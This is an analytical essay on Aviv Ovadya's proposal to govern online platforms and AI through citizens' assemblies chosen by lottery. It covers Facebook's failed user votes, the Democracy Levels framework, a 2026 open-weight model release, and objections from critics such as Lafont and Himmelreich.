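# Aviv Ovadya's "Reimagining Democracy for AI" and the proposal to govern AI through citizens' assemblies

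## Citizens' assemblies and the origin of platform democracy

Platform democracy is a proposal for large online platforms to settle their hardest policy questions by having a representative group of ordinary people, picked by lottery, study each question and then vote on it. The technologist Aviv Ovadya put it forward in October 2021 in *Towards Platform Democracy*, a working paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. He started from the question "who decides?" The rules on Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms for political advertising, privacy and recommendations affect billions of people. Chief executives or powerful governments make those rules, and Ovadya argues that often neither has much to gain from serving the public.

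Ovadya studied computer science at MIT and now heads the AI & Democracy Foundation. He has advised efforts at Meta, Twitter and OpenAI, according to *Aviv Ovadya*, a profile by the non-profit DemocracyNext, so he has been involved with some of the companies he writes about. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, he extended platform democracy to artificial intelligence and proposed that AI companies, governments or the United Nations convene citizens' assemblies to help decide how powerful AI systems should behave. In this debate, AI alignment means making an AI system operate according to chosen principles. An AI constitution, which some developers call a model spec, is the written set of principles that a developer uses to shape how its models behave.

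### How a citizens' assembly works

Sortition means choosing people by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group matches the make-up of the population. A minipublic is a small group chosen this way to deliberate on behalf of everyone else. A citizens' assembly is a minipublic that learns about an issue, deliberates over days or weeks, and votes on its own recommendations. The idea goes back to ancient Athens. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* puts the number of citizens' assemblies at more than 600 and cites an OECD database of 733 representative deliberative processes between 1986 and October 2023. France convened an assembly on climate policy after the Yellow Vest protests. Ireland convened one on abortion, but its members only advised, and voters changed the constitution in a later referendum.

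Ovadya divides the standard process into three phases: selection, learning and deliberation. Organisers select members by lottery and pay them for their time, ideally also providing childcare, travel and an internet connection, since otherwise the seats go to people who can afford to give up a weekend. In the learning phase, which lasts one to three weekends, groups with a stake in the issue brief the members, who discuss the material in small groups with trained facilitators. Deliberation takes at least one more weekend, during which members explore possible proposals, debate them and vote. Organisers broadcast the plenary hearings and keep the small-group discussions private. Ovadya expects the broadcasts to matter a good deal, because viewers who watch people like themselves work through the evidence may accept a conclusion they would otherwise have rejected.

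To answer the common doubt that a randomly chosen group can deliberate well, Ovadya's Belfer Center paper relies on *The Crisis of Democracy and the Science of Deliberation*, a 2019 review in Science by John Dryzek and colleagues. They report that ordinary people deliberate well when the setting is well arranged and can see through manipulative political symbolism, and that even groups of like-minded partisans do not polarise under deliberative conditions. The examples Ovadya quotes from the review include Colombia, Belgium, Northern Ireland and Bosnia. None involves a company convening an assembly about its own product, where the company pays for the process and has a financial stake in the outcome.

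Like a citizens' assembly, a deliberative poll begins with a representative sample, briefs the participants and gives them time to talk. But the poll's organisers write the proposals beforehand and survey participants before and after to measure how their opinions changed, whereas an assembly's members write proposals themselves. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* gives two sample questions that show when this difference matters. "Should we continue building nuclear power plants?" is easy to put to a poll. How a country should cut its emissions to 40% of their 1990 level is an open question, so whoever drafts the list of options makes much of the decision before the poll begins.

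### Why organisers adjust the lottery

Ovadya gives a range of 40 to 800 members for these processes. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the smallest group that needs a voice. If *n* members are drawn purely at random, a group that makes up a share *p* of the population has a (1 − *p*)^*n* probability of getting no seat. The figures in the next paragraph are the author's own calculations for such draws.

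A group that is 5% of the population has about a 0.6% chance of getting no seats in a 100-member assembly and about a 12% chance of getting two or fewer, where its fair share is five. Representing small groups is much harder in a global assembly. A country with 0.5% of the world's people, or some 40 million inhabitants, has about a 61% chance of getting no seats in an assembly of 100 and about a 2% chance in an assembly of 800.

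Organisers therefore stratify the lottery. They set the number of seats for each age band, region or level of education and draw at random within those limits, so that the 5% group always gets its five seats. Stratifying also helps correct for differences between people who accept an invitation and people who ignore it, but only on traits that the organisers measure. A group can match the census on age and schooling and still contain far too many people who enjoy meetings. In a global assembly of 100, stratifying cannot give the small country its fair share, which is half a seat, so the organisers must group countries into regions or pay for more members.

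### Facebook's user votes

Facebook had already tried a more familiar democratic tool, the referendum, and Ovadya calls the attempt "a useless failure". In February 2009 the company faced protests over a change to its terms that let it keep using people's information after they left the site. It responded by announcing that it would open its governing documents to comment and a vote (Facebook, 2009). According to *A Democracy called Facebook?* by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, a proposed change that drew more than 7,000 user comments went to a seven-day vote, and the result bound the company only if 30% of active users took part.

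Three votes followed. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* and the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) give the count for the first. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* gives the count for the second. Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president, published the third count in *Our Site Governance Vote*.

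| Vote | Voters | Users | Turnout | Result | Facebook's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | over 600,000 | about 200 million | 0.32% | about 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | over 900 million | about 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | over 1 billion | about 0.06% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them, which ended the votes |

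No vote came near 30% turnout, which would have required about 60 million voters in 2009 and more than 300 million by the end of 2012. In 2009, when users agreed with the company, Facebook waived the threshold and treated the result as valid. Users disagreed with the company in both 2012 votes, and each time it applied the rule that a vote below 30% was only advisory.

People who have studied the votes disagree about whom to blame. The Los Angeles Times writer David Sarno thought the subject was hopeless because the two documents were long and so alike that working out the difference took an hour. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 user comments from around the final vote and found people complaining that they had never heard of it, or had found the notice in a spam folder a day late. Users also had to accept or reject a whole document and could not vote on its parts. Schrage maintained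 that the company had made substantial efforts to tell people through emails and their news feeds. Facebook said it was ending the votes because the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, as CBS News reported in *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues*.

In *Imagining a Roadmap to User-Led Governance of Meta*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) rejects altogether the idea that users were apathetic. He calls the system "dupe process", a show of fair procedure with almost no chance of changing anything. He argues that the low bar for triggering a vote drew people in, and the high bar for a binding result then made their effort worthless. The June 2012 vote partly supports his argument. The privacy activist Max Schrems built a website that gathered the 7,000 comments needed to trigger a vote, but organised users still had no realistic way to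 win one.

The threshold cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a threshold of 1% would also have voided all three results. Most people sensibly decline to spend an hour reading to cast one vote among hundreds of millions. Sortition gives them more reason to do the reading, since a member of a 100-person assembly has a hundredth of the say and is paid for the work. It also removes the need for mass turnout. But it does not address Frazier's objection, because a company that convenes an assembly can still write the rule that determines when the result counts.

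### The platform assembly

Ovadya's version of that rule appears in his worked example, an assembly on political advertising on Facebook in the United States. It has six steps.

1. **Initiation.** Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gives a fixed lump sum to an impartial organisation that runs such assemblies, together with a set question: what types of political ads should Facebook allow in the United States, and with what targeting options?
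2. **Commitment.** He promises to adopt every recommendation that wins more than, say, 70% of the assembly's vote, except where it would break local law. Alternatively or in addition, he promises a detailed explanation whenever Facebook does not implement a recommendation with more than 50%.
3. **Stakeholder invitations.** The organisation invites political leaders, civil society groups, academics and Facebook's own decision-makers to argue before the assembly for the policies they prefer.
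4. **Sign-up.** Every Facebook user in the country, and potentially non-users whom the decision affects, may join the pool from which the lottery fills about 100 seats.
5. **Assembly.** The members go through selection, learning and deliberation. They can ask to hear further experts, they draft and amend proposals in small groups, and they vote on each one.
6. **Response.** Facebook implements the proposals or answers them, as it promised in the second step.

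Ovadya estimates that the whole process could take under three months, depending on the scope of the question. He would begin with a single country and a single dominant language. Later, assemblies could be global, and several platforms could commit to following the result of one assembly.

How much power the company gives up depends almost entirely on the second step. Under the stronger promise, 71 members out of 100 can set Facebook's advertising policy. Under the weaker one, 51 can oblige the company to publish its reasons for not following their recommendations, and Ovadya's wording allows a chief executive to offer only the weaker promise. The company also keeps a good deal of control in the first step, because it picks the question. It could send political ads to an assembly and keep control of the design of its recommendation system. Once the process is under way, however, the company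 has little room to adjust the terms in response to where the members are heading, because the money, the question and the promise are already fixed and a neutral organisation is in charge.

A lottery among volunteers over-represents people who care enough about political ads to sign up, and stratifying by age or region will not correct this. Ovadya acknowledges the general problem and asks organisers to make the initial pool as comprehensive as possible, with enough support that anyone selected can take part.

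### Assemblies and the Oversight Board

By 2021 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, had already handed some decisions to an outside body, the Oversight Board. This panel of experts reviews the company's choices to remove or keep particular posts. Facebook picked the first members, who nominate their successors, and committed $130 million to the project, according to the newsletter Platformer's *To build trust, platforms should try a little democracy* (2022).

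Ovadya credits the Board with real independence and serious work, but writes that "it is still an elite body". In a platform assembly, experts testify and the people affected by the policy decide. He argues that these people have little money or reputation to gain by favouring the company, a political party or an interest group. He concedes that a popular mandate may matter less for applying existing rules to a single post, which resembles a judge's work, but considers it crucial for writing the rules, which resembles legislation. The two bodies could work together, with the Board choosing which issues go to an assembly.

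The comparison is less favorable to assemblies on binding power. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* confirms that Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts, but Frazier notes that the Board's broader recommendations do not bind the company. Meta has thus accepted outside authority over single cases but kept control of policy, which Ovadya wants assemblies to decide.

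### The Twitter pilot

For a few months in 2022, a trial looked close. In June, Ovadya told Platformer that several major platforms were evaluating the approach, with support from their leadership and good results from early pilots, but he would not name them. Later that month, in the seminar talk *Towards Platform Democracy*, Ovadya (2022) described working with large platforms to start pilots on "hot potato issues" such as political ads. By then, Meta had run a first set of pilots on climate content, in which participants voted on options the company supplied.

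Ovadya disclosed in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* that he had also worked with Twitter to set up a pilot, which stalled when the company changed hands. He gives no details of the pilot's question or of what Twitter had promised to do with the answer. Fortune (2022) reported that Elon Musk took control in late October 2022 and immediately fired the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the top lawyer. In December the company also dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of volunteer experts with no decision-making authority. It told members by email that it was "reevaluating how best to bring external insights".

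## Ovadya's case for governing AI democratically

A year after the sale of Twitter, Ovadya extended his argument from platforms to AI. The case he makes in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* has five steps.

1. AI undermines assumptions on which democracies and the international order rest, because machines can increasingly imitate what people do and produce. Ovadya's examples include deepfakes in elections, mass surveillance in autocracies and AI-assisted biological attacks by nonstate groups.
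2. On its present course, AI may lead to one of two bad outcomes. Under "autocratic centralization", powerful corporations or authoritarian countries control extraordinarily powerful systems by themselves. Under "ungovernable decentralization", everyone has unrestricted access to those systems and can use them to cause massive, irreversible harm.
3. Avoiding both outcomes takes decisions about AI that people with different values, in different countries, will accept.
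4. Minipublics can make such decisions.
5. AI is advancing far faster than the capacity to run minipublics on it, so investment has to start now.

The fourth step has the most evidence behind it. Governments at every level have convened minipublics hundreds of times, and Meta had recently run a deliberation across 32 countries in 19 languages. This record shows that organisers can bring such a group together and get an answer from it, but not whether people outside the group, especially those in another country, will accept that answer. Ovadya writes that minipublics can, "at least in theory", give legitimate answers for any population.

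Ovadya mostly assumes the second step. He explains why nobody can undo the open release of a model, but he does not show that ordinary regulation, or competition among many companies, would fail to keep AI between the two extremes. He also assumes that whoever holds power over AI might agree to share it. His evidence is that nearly all the leading developers had begun exploring democratic processes, but exploring them commits the developers to very little.

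He calls his alternative "combined democratic centralization and democratic decentralization" but does not define either term. Based on the rest of the essay, he seems to mean that people would decide jointly on the default values of AI systems and on the few dangers that affect everyone, while users would decide much of the rest for themselves.

### Four innovations

Ovadya's plan relies on four innovations. The first is representative deliberation, his term for citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and similar minipublics. These have 40 to 800 members, who often give 40 hours or more each, so organisers must pay for roughly 1,600 to 32,000 hours of their time.

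In *Democracy as Approximation* (2024), an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, he explains why so few people should get so much support. He argues that every real democratic procedure is a rough approximation of an ideal that would require more attention than people have. In an election, each voter gives a little attention to choosing representatives, who then have a lot to give to decisions. In a referendum, everyone gives a little to every question. Open consultations get a moderate amount from whoever cares most and has the time, including businesses that stand to gain. A minipublic concentrates a great deal of attention in a small sample, but almost everyone else has no part in the decision.

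The ideals also conflict. One is to give an equal voice to everyone a decision affects, and another is to give more voice to people it affects more. A lottery with equal chances follows the first, so a translator whose job is at stake is no more likely to get a seat than someone who barely uses AI.

Ovadya's second innovation, AI augmentation, is partly meant to help people sampled from the whole world deliberate without a common language. He expects AI to translate, explain cultural differences and do some of the work of human facilitators, who are expensive to train and hire. AI could also summarise evidence, particularly if developers can stop models from inventing facts.

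Software can also include many more people than an assembly can seat. In collective-response systems such as Polis and Remesh, participants react to one another's statements and the software searches for consensus. Nobody can read thousands of statements, so each person votes on a few, and a machine-learning model estimates their votes on the rest. Ovadya warns that bias in the model can distort those estimates. He also concedes that it makes sense to be cautious about using AI to govern AI, but thinks governance may not keep up without AI.

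The third innovation, democracy-as-a-service, is to have outside organisations run the process. Some, such as newDemocracy and Healthy Democracy, already run deliberations for governments. They apply what they learn from one job to the next, and they keep the company that hires them separate from the assembly's members. But the company is still their customer, and a provider that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

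An assembly has no effect unless someone with power acts on its result, however well a provider runs it. The fourth innovation, platform democracy extended to AI, is meant to address this by having the companies themselves commission the deliberations. Ovadya finds it deeply problematic that corporations have so much power. But he also sees benefits in limiting governments' power over them, because both elected and autocratic leaders have an incentive to entrench themselves.

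### Revising AI constitutions

Ovadya proposes two uses for these assemblies. The first is alignment, which involves both choosing the principles an AI system should follow and engineering the system to follow them. Assemblies help only with choosing the principles. Users can make some of these choices themselves, but every system needs default values, and some limits on severe harm may have to apply whatever the user wants. At present, mainly AI companies set these defaults and limits. Ovadya argues that the stakes grow as AI systems move from narrow tasks such as translation to pursuing complex goals on their own.

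Ovadya suggests that a company such as OpenAI or Google, or a consortium of companies, convene an AI-augmented assembly every quarter and update its AI constitution accordingly. This timetable is demanding, since he estimated in 2021 that a single platform assembly could take up to three months. Each assembly might finish only as the next began.

### Global agreements and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

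The second use is global agreements, such as a rule that developers must train AI systems not to help anyone make chemical or biological weapons. The United Nations or a group of international organisations would convene the assembly, and its findings would complement ordinary diplomacy. Ovadya would reserve such agreements for issues that significantly affect everyone.

Ovadya's hardest case is the open release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Open release makes research easier and loosens corporate control. But anyone who has the weights may be able to retrain the model to remove its guardrails, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Ovadya reports, without endorsing it, the argument that some releases might therefore need to be banned worldwide.

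Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, faced a choice of this kind in the autumn of 2026. On 23 October, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model and promised the full weights by 4 November. By the next day the weights were public, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's hacking ability amid fears of AI-powered cyberattacks.

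Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, then tested how well its models could attack real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing the material reduced the gain over that model by about a sixth.

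That may have been a sensible balance. A security researcher might want a stronger free model for finding flaws, while a hospital with old software might want a much weaker one. Moonshot chose for both, which supports Ovadya's complaint about who decides.

The case also exposes problems with his remedy. The deadline for the weights came only twelve days after the announcement, so a quarterly assembly could easily have met too late. A stricter rule for Moonshot alone would have achieved little, because DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot. Any useful rule would have to bind both companies, which would probably require the Chinese government's support.

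Ovadya sees some hope that China would take part in deliberations on AI. Parts of China have run deliberations, Chinese citizens took part in a pilot of a global climate assembly, and such processes do not directly threaten the country's leaders. But his hope depends on China controlling how the proceedings and results are broadcast at home. This condition undercuts his account of legitimacy, in which people accept an unexpected result because they have watched others like themselves reach it.

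### Schedules and funding

*Reimagining Democracy for AI* offers four ways to schedule assemblies:

- **When needed.** The convener calls an assembly each time a question arises.
- **At regular intervals.** Assemblies meet every month or quarter, and the convener can settle the exact question just before the start, which removes the delay of setting one up.
- **Continuously.** Deliberation never stops, which Ovadya thinks could be particularly helpful for alignment.
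- **As linked bodies.** In the Ostbelgien Model, named after the German-speaking region of Belgium, a small minipublic picks the most important questions and a larger one deliberates on them. The two can also act as checks on each other.

The Ostbelgien Model is the only one of these designed to prevent the convener from choosing the question. It would fix a weakness in the 2021 platform assembly, where the company chose the question.

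All four need more trained organisers than exist, and in many countries even a proper lottery is difficult to run. Ovadya was therefore exploring a fund to design, test and evaluate democratic processes, and he urged governments to set up similar funds. He also wanted AI companies to set money aside in advance for any process that met stated criteria, to give providers a reason to develop one.

Ovadya has a stake in this proposal. He disclosed in the essay that he was advising OpenAI's grant programme, which was to fund ten projects on democratic ways to align and govern AI. He was also a research fellow at newDemocracy, one of the providers he cites as examples. He heads the AI & Democracy Foundation, which works to build the "supply" of democratic systems and unlock "demand" for them, and whose team has supported pilots at several leading AI companies. The growing interest he reports from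 such companies is demand for the kind of work his organisation does.

### The Democracy Levels

The essay gives no test for whether a company's process is democratic, so a company could survey its users and call that democratic. In *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) supplied a scale for how democratic a process is. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) developed the scale in *Position: Democratic AI is Possible*, a paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

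Some of the co-authors had their own interests in the subject. Smitha Milli and Manon Revel worked at Meta's AI research labs, and Andrew Konya worked at Remesh. The foundation lists seven of the 13 on its team. The paper still puts Meta's forums on AI at the second-lowest level.

Ovadya and colleagues count a process as democratic if it involves "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". "Unilateral authority" is their term for the company or regulator that would otherwise decide alone. The level of democracy depends on which of five roles have passed from that authority to democratic processes: informing decisions, specifying options, making decisions, initiating the process, and metagovernance (deciding how the decision-making system itself works). Their worked example is a set of rules on how an AI system may persuade people. In the table, the authority is a company.

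| Level | Power of the democratic process | Rules on persuasion by AI |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None; the authority holds all formal power to decide | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Its results inform the authority, which starts a process when it wants one and chooses the remit | The process produces recommendations, and the company interprets them and writes the rules |
| L2 | It produces a fully specified decision that takes effect by default; the authority can amend or veto it only through a process or criteria fixed in advance | The process produces finished rules, and the company implements them as written unless it amends or vetoes them |
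| L3 | Its decisions bind the authority, which has no veto, provided they are feasible (for example technically and legally) and within the remit | The company implements the rules as written unless a procedure set up beforehand finds them infeasible |
| L4 | The authority commits in advance to start binding processes in a given domain whenever a stated condition arises | A process updates the rules every year, or whenever the company is about to deploy a newly pretrained model |
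| L5 | The authority gives up the domain to an adaptive "constitutional order", a system of checks and balances that determines when and how to use democratic processes | Democratic bodies that check one another, such as several minipublics, also control when and how to reopen the rules |

Suppose the members vote that a chatbot must never argue for a political candidate unless the user asks it to. At L1 the company can write a weaker rule and still truthfully report that it consulted the public. At L2 the members' wording goes into the model spec unless the company vetoes it. How much stronger L2 is than L1 depends on the criteria for a veto, and the difference is small if they include "harm to the business."

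At L3 the company no longer has a veto, and the dispute is over what counts as feasible. No developer can guarantee that a model will follow a rule every time, so a company that dislikes a rule can easily call it infeasible unless someone else decides. Ovadya's 2021 platform assembly would be roughly L3 if the company promised to adopt its recommendations, and closer to L1 if the company promised only to explain refusals.

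At L4, whether an assembly is called depends on how the trigger is worded. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so a trigger limited to "newly pretrained" models would not have applied to it, even though its score on the hacking test had more than doubled. At L5, the members could notice the gap and change the trigger themselves.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one that decides on new model releases at L2 and on its model spec at L4. A remit can also limit how long a decision lasts, for instance to two years or until a model passes a particular benchmark.

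### Testing the quality of a process

The levels measure how much power a process has, not whether it deserves that power. To help judge whether it does, Ovadya and colleagues designed the Democratic System Card, a three-part questionnaire.

Process quality covers the work of the organisation that runs the deliberation. The card includes questions about whether the people who propose and make decisions represent the population, have the important information, and have enough time and support to get past their first reactions. Other questions cover whether the result is specific enough to implement, whether the process can withstand manipulation and low turnout, and whether outsiders can understand and verify what happened.

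Delegation concerns whether the authority has made the process part of its operations, committed itself to the outcome, and has the technical and legal means to bind itself. Trust requires the public to know about the process, be willing to take part, and accept its legitimacy. It also requires outside watchdogs strong enough to hold the authority to its promises.

Two sample cards show how this works. One describes a hypothetical assembly of 100 UK citizens who spend 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion. It scores well on representation, though the organisers and the government frame the question. The other covers the Habermas Machine, a real system by Tessler and colleagues. Participants write their opinions, a language model drafts group statements, a second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. Participants then criticise the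 winning statement, and the system revises it. According to the card, the system does not make the group representative, gives participants no background information, and is vulnerable to people who misstate their views to shift the result. It could help an assembly find common ground, but would be a poor basis for a binding rule by itself.

Each card ends with a judgement about the highest level of power the process can be trusted with in its context. There are no scores or pass marks, so two careful assessors could disagree. The level itself is easier to establish, because anyone can compare it with the company's written promises.

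A poor process does limited damage at L1, where the company can ignore a foolish or rigged recommendation, but at L3 the recommendation takes effect and the company can't veto it. Greater power also gives outsiders more reason to interfere, and Ovadya expects any democratic institution with real power to attract people who want to exploit it. Ovadya and colleagues warn of a backlash if someone subverts a process or if a decision that sounded good proves counterproductive. The public might then lose trust in later assemblies, even well-run ones.

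Facebook's rules for user votes came close to L4, since enough user comments triggered a vote that could bind the company. But the design could not cope with low turnout, one of the weaknesses the card covers.

### Which decisions to share

Not every decision is worth an assembly. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for sharing power when three conditions hold:

- the decision has costs or benefits for people other than the authority;
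- those people cannot easily or reasonably opt out of its effects;
- the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the democratic process.

Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, and major changes to the behaviour of models that many people depend on economically or emotionally. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro plausibly meets all three conditions, because the victims of a cyberattack have no say in which models the attacker can download. A chatbot's default tone usually does not meet them, since a user can change it or switch to another product.

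A longer checklist, the Levels Decision Tool, then helps an authority choose which level to aim for. Public distrust of the authority and conflict between powerful stakeholders are reasons to aim higher, while emergencies and clear existing law are reasons to aim lower. Ovadya and colleagues intend the tool for advocates as well as companies, but below L4 the company still decides whether a question goes to an assembly.

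## Rival answers to who should decide

Simpler alternatives to Ovadya's proposal include letting elected governments regulate AI, leaving companies in control of it, and letting users choose for themselves. Some critics of the assemblies deny that a hundred people drawn by lot have any authority over everyone else. Others expect companies to use assemblies to look democratic while keeping their power.

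### Elected governments

Democracies already have ways to control dangerous products. Legislatures pass laws, agencies apply them, and voters can remove the politicians responsible. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, makes five objections to broad participation:

1. It rests on weak grounds, because AI creates no new demand for democratic legitimacy.
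2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing institutions.
3. It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks some problems and creates others.
5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate the calls for it.

He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind the first objection. Participation is expensive and slow and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification, such as coercive power over people or pervasive effects on their lives. Himmelreich thinks AI provides neither, because it coerces only where the state already does, as in the courts, and its wide effects come from the society around it. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people cannot opt out of AI once hospitals,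 banks and courts depend on it. That seems right, but it only shows that somebody accountable should govern AI. People cannot easily opt out of the electricity grid either, and ordinary regulators govern it.

The objection that democratic governance takes too much time mostly doesn't apply to Ovadya's proposal, because his assemblies are small. A hundred members who each give 40 hours spend 4,000 hours in total, compared with five million hours for a referendum in which ten million voters each read for half an hour. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, Himmelreich favours a deliberative approach to governing AI, so his view is closer to Ovadya's than the title of his paper suggests.

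The objection that citizens' assemblies are redundant because governments can regulate AI is harder for Ovadya to answer. He and his colleagues agree that government action is crucial but consider it insufficient alone. They argue that developers know more about their systems and can act faster than legislators, that politicians may use control over AI to entrench themselves, and that AI's effects cross borders. In his Belfer Center paper, Ovadya added that governments could run the assemblies themselves but might lack the political will. He and his colleagues propose that companies experiment first and governments then adopt the methods that work.

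American politics in 2026 supports his doubts about political will. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies instead signed a "morally binding" commitment. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

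But a government that will not regulate AI companies is also unlikely to make them obey an assembly. Ovadya's reply works best for decisions that cross borders, since no national legislature represents everyone those decisions affect. Within a single democracy, he has not shown that an assembly convened by a company would be better than one convened by a regulator, which his framework also allows.

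### AI companies

Companies know their systems best and can change a model faster than a legislature can change a law. Their executives also have duties to shareholders, and a view made famous by the economist Milton Friedman holds that a company does the most good for society by maximising its profits. Ovadya and colleagues reply that this holds only if the company bears the costs it imposes on others, which generally requires effective government action. They also consider shareholder pressure too slow and blunt for the pace of AI.

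Anthropic's structure already limits pressure from investors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. This may protect safety work from investors who want quick profits. It also means that anyone who defends Anthropic's right to decide has to defend the trustees' judgement as well as the company's duties to shareholders.

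The companies' claim to superior knowledge is strongest on technical questions. Suppose AI labs agreed on capability limits for their models, and each lab had to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The labs would need a way to measure capability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Choosing that measure takes expertise that few people outside the labs have, but engineers have no special authority on how much risk to accept before passing a limit. Ovadya and colleagues draw the same distinction. They don't want non-experts to make technical decisions, but they argue that many choices about AI depend on values, and that citizens' assemblies have dealt with equally complex problems by consulting experts. In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate, because assembly members who don't understand perplexity can't tell whether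 a limit expressed in it would do what they want. They therefore depend heavily on the experts the organisers invite.

Ovadya also has to explain why companies would give up power. He and his colleagues argue that sharing some decisions costs a company much less than complying with regulation later, being broken up under antitrust law, or losing market value because the public no longer trusts it. In his Belfer Center paper, he adds that chief executives often don't want to be held responsible for divisive decisions. That reason applies whatever governments do, but the argument about costs depends on a credible threat of regulation, which the White House commitment weakened in the United States.

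### Individual users

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended giving people more freedom to use AI as they like. In an interview that Austin quotes, he argued that AI's benefits and people's agency justify accepting "some bad things happening". In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley makes a more principled case for individual choice. He criticises "homogenizing democracy", in which a majority identifies the supposedly true values and pushes everyone else to go along. He compares this with religion, where liberal norms stop Christians from forcing other people into church. A devout user and an irreverent one can each have the assistant they want without harming the other, so an assembly seems to have little reason to pick one for both.

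Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should ideally make most decisions, except when the effects fall on society as a whole, when third parties could be significantly harmed, or when people's choices differ from what they would want on reflection. They add that switching can be difficult, particularly when an AI system is built into a device. Ovadya's 2021 paper also notes that few people change their existing settings, and that those most at risk of extremism often seek out communities that encourage it.

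The reply succeeds on third-party harms, since the victim of a cyberattack has no say in the attacker's choice of model. Austin makes the same complaint about Altman, whom nobody elected to decide how much harm others should accept. The exception for reflective preferences is much weaker. Someone who spends every evening talking to a chatbot might regret it on reflection, but the same could be true of television, and an assembly with the power to correct such choices could interfere in almost anything.

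### Lafont's objection to deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, doubts that a minipublic should decide anything for other people. In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she argues that handing decisions to a minipublic bypasses public debate and requires everyone outside the room to defer blindly. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, separates three meanings of "blind":

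- **Political.** A person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would make themselves if they thought it through with the relevant information.
- **Reflective.** A person has no reason of any other kind to defer to this decision-maker, such as its good judgement.
- **Informational.** A person knows nothing about the issue.

Lafont objects that people who must accept the verdict of a random sample defer blindly, like a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. They may understand the issue and admire the members' hard work but still have no idea whether the members share their values. Their consent wouldn't make the arrangement democratic, she argues, since people who freely authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy, even if they can later change their minds. In her view, those who impose rules on others owe them reasons that address their actual views, however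 mistaken those views seem.

Ovadya's answer relies on broadcasting the proceedings, which he calls "parascaling" in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*. The broadcasts can cure informational blindness and may give viewers some reason to trust the members' judgement. They do much less about political blindness, because a viewer can follow every session and still not know how people with different values will vote. Ovadya adds that the best processes also pass comments from the public to the members. These comments give outsiders some influence, but the members can ignore them.

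A better defence is statistical. Suppose that 60% of a population would support a rule after proper deliberation. A purely random assembly of 100 people would then have about a 97% chance of backing it by majority. Someone outside the assembly who doesn't know which side they would take after deliberating has about a 59% chance of agreeing with its decision, a little better than a coin toss. Lafont accepts a similar argument about majority rule, that citizens are not deferring blindly if they have good grounds to believe it will usually give them their way.

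The defence fails for people who know they belong to the other 40%. A member of a small religious community may have good reason to expect the assembly to decide against them on, say, how chatbots should discuss faith with children. If they lost an election, they could campaign for a different result next time, but the members of an assembly leave once their work is done. A global assembly would put many groups in this position.

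A post on the blog Equality by Lot, *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one, so that the public can examine its bills before they become law. This could work within a state, but neither AI companies nor the world as a whole has an elected chamber.

Lafont sees a use for minipublics that contribute to public debate without deciding for the public. An assembly at L1, where results only inform the company, would largely avoid her objection, but critics could easily accuse the company of staging participation.

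### Participation-washing

Abeba Birhane and colleagues, whom Maas and Moreno Inglés quote, warned in 2022 that participation can legitimise unfair power and that companies can use the results for their own benefit. Mona Sloane and colleagues call such exercises "participation-washing". Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest asking whether participants can refuse to have the system built at all. Organisers rarely offer that option, and members of Ovadya's quarterly assembly on an AI constitution wouldn't have it either unless the company put it in the remit.

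In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the OpenAI grant programme that Ovadya advised, and interviewed some of its teams. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the tech industry, where a company would not set the terms.

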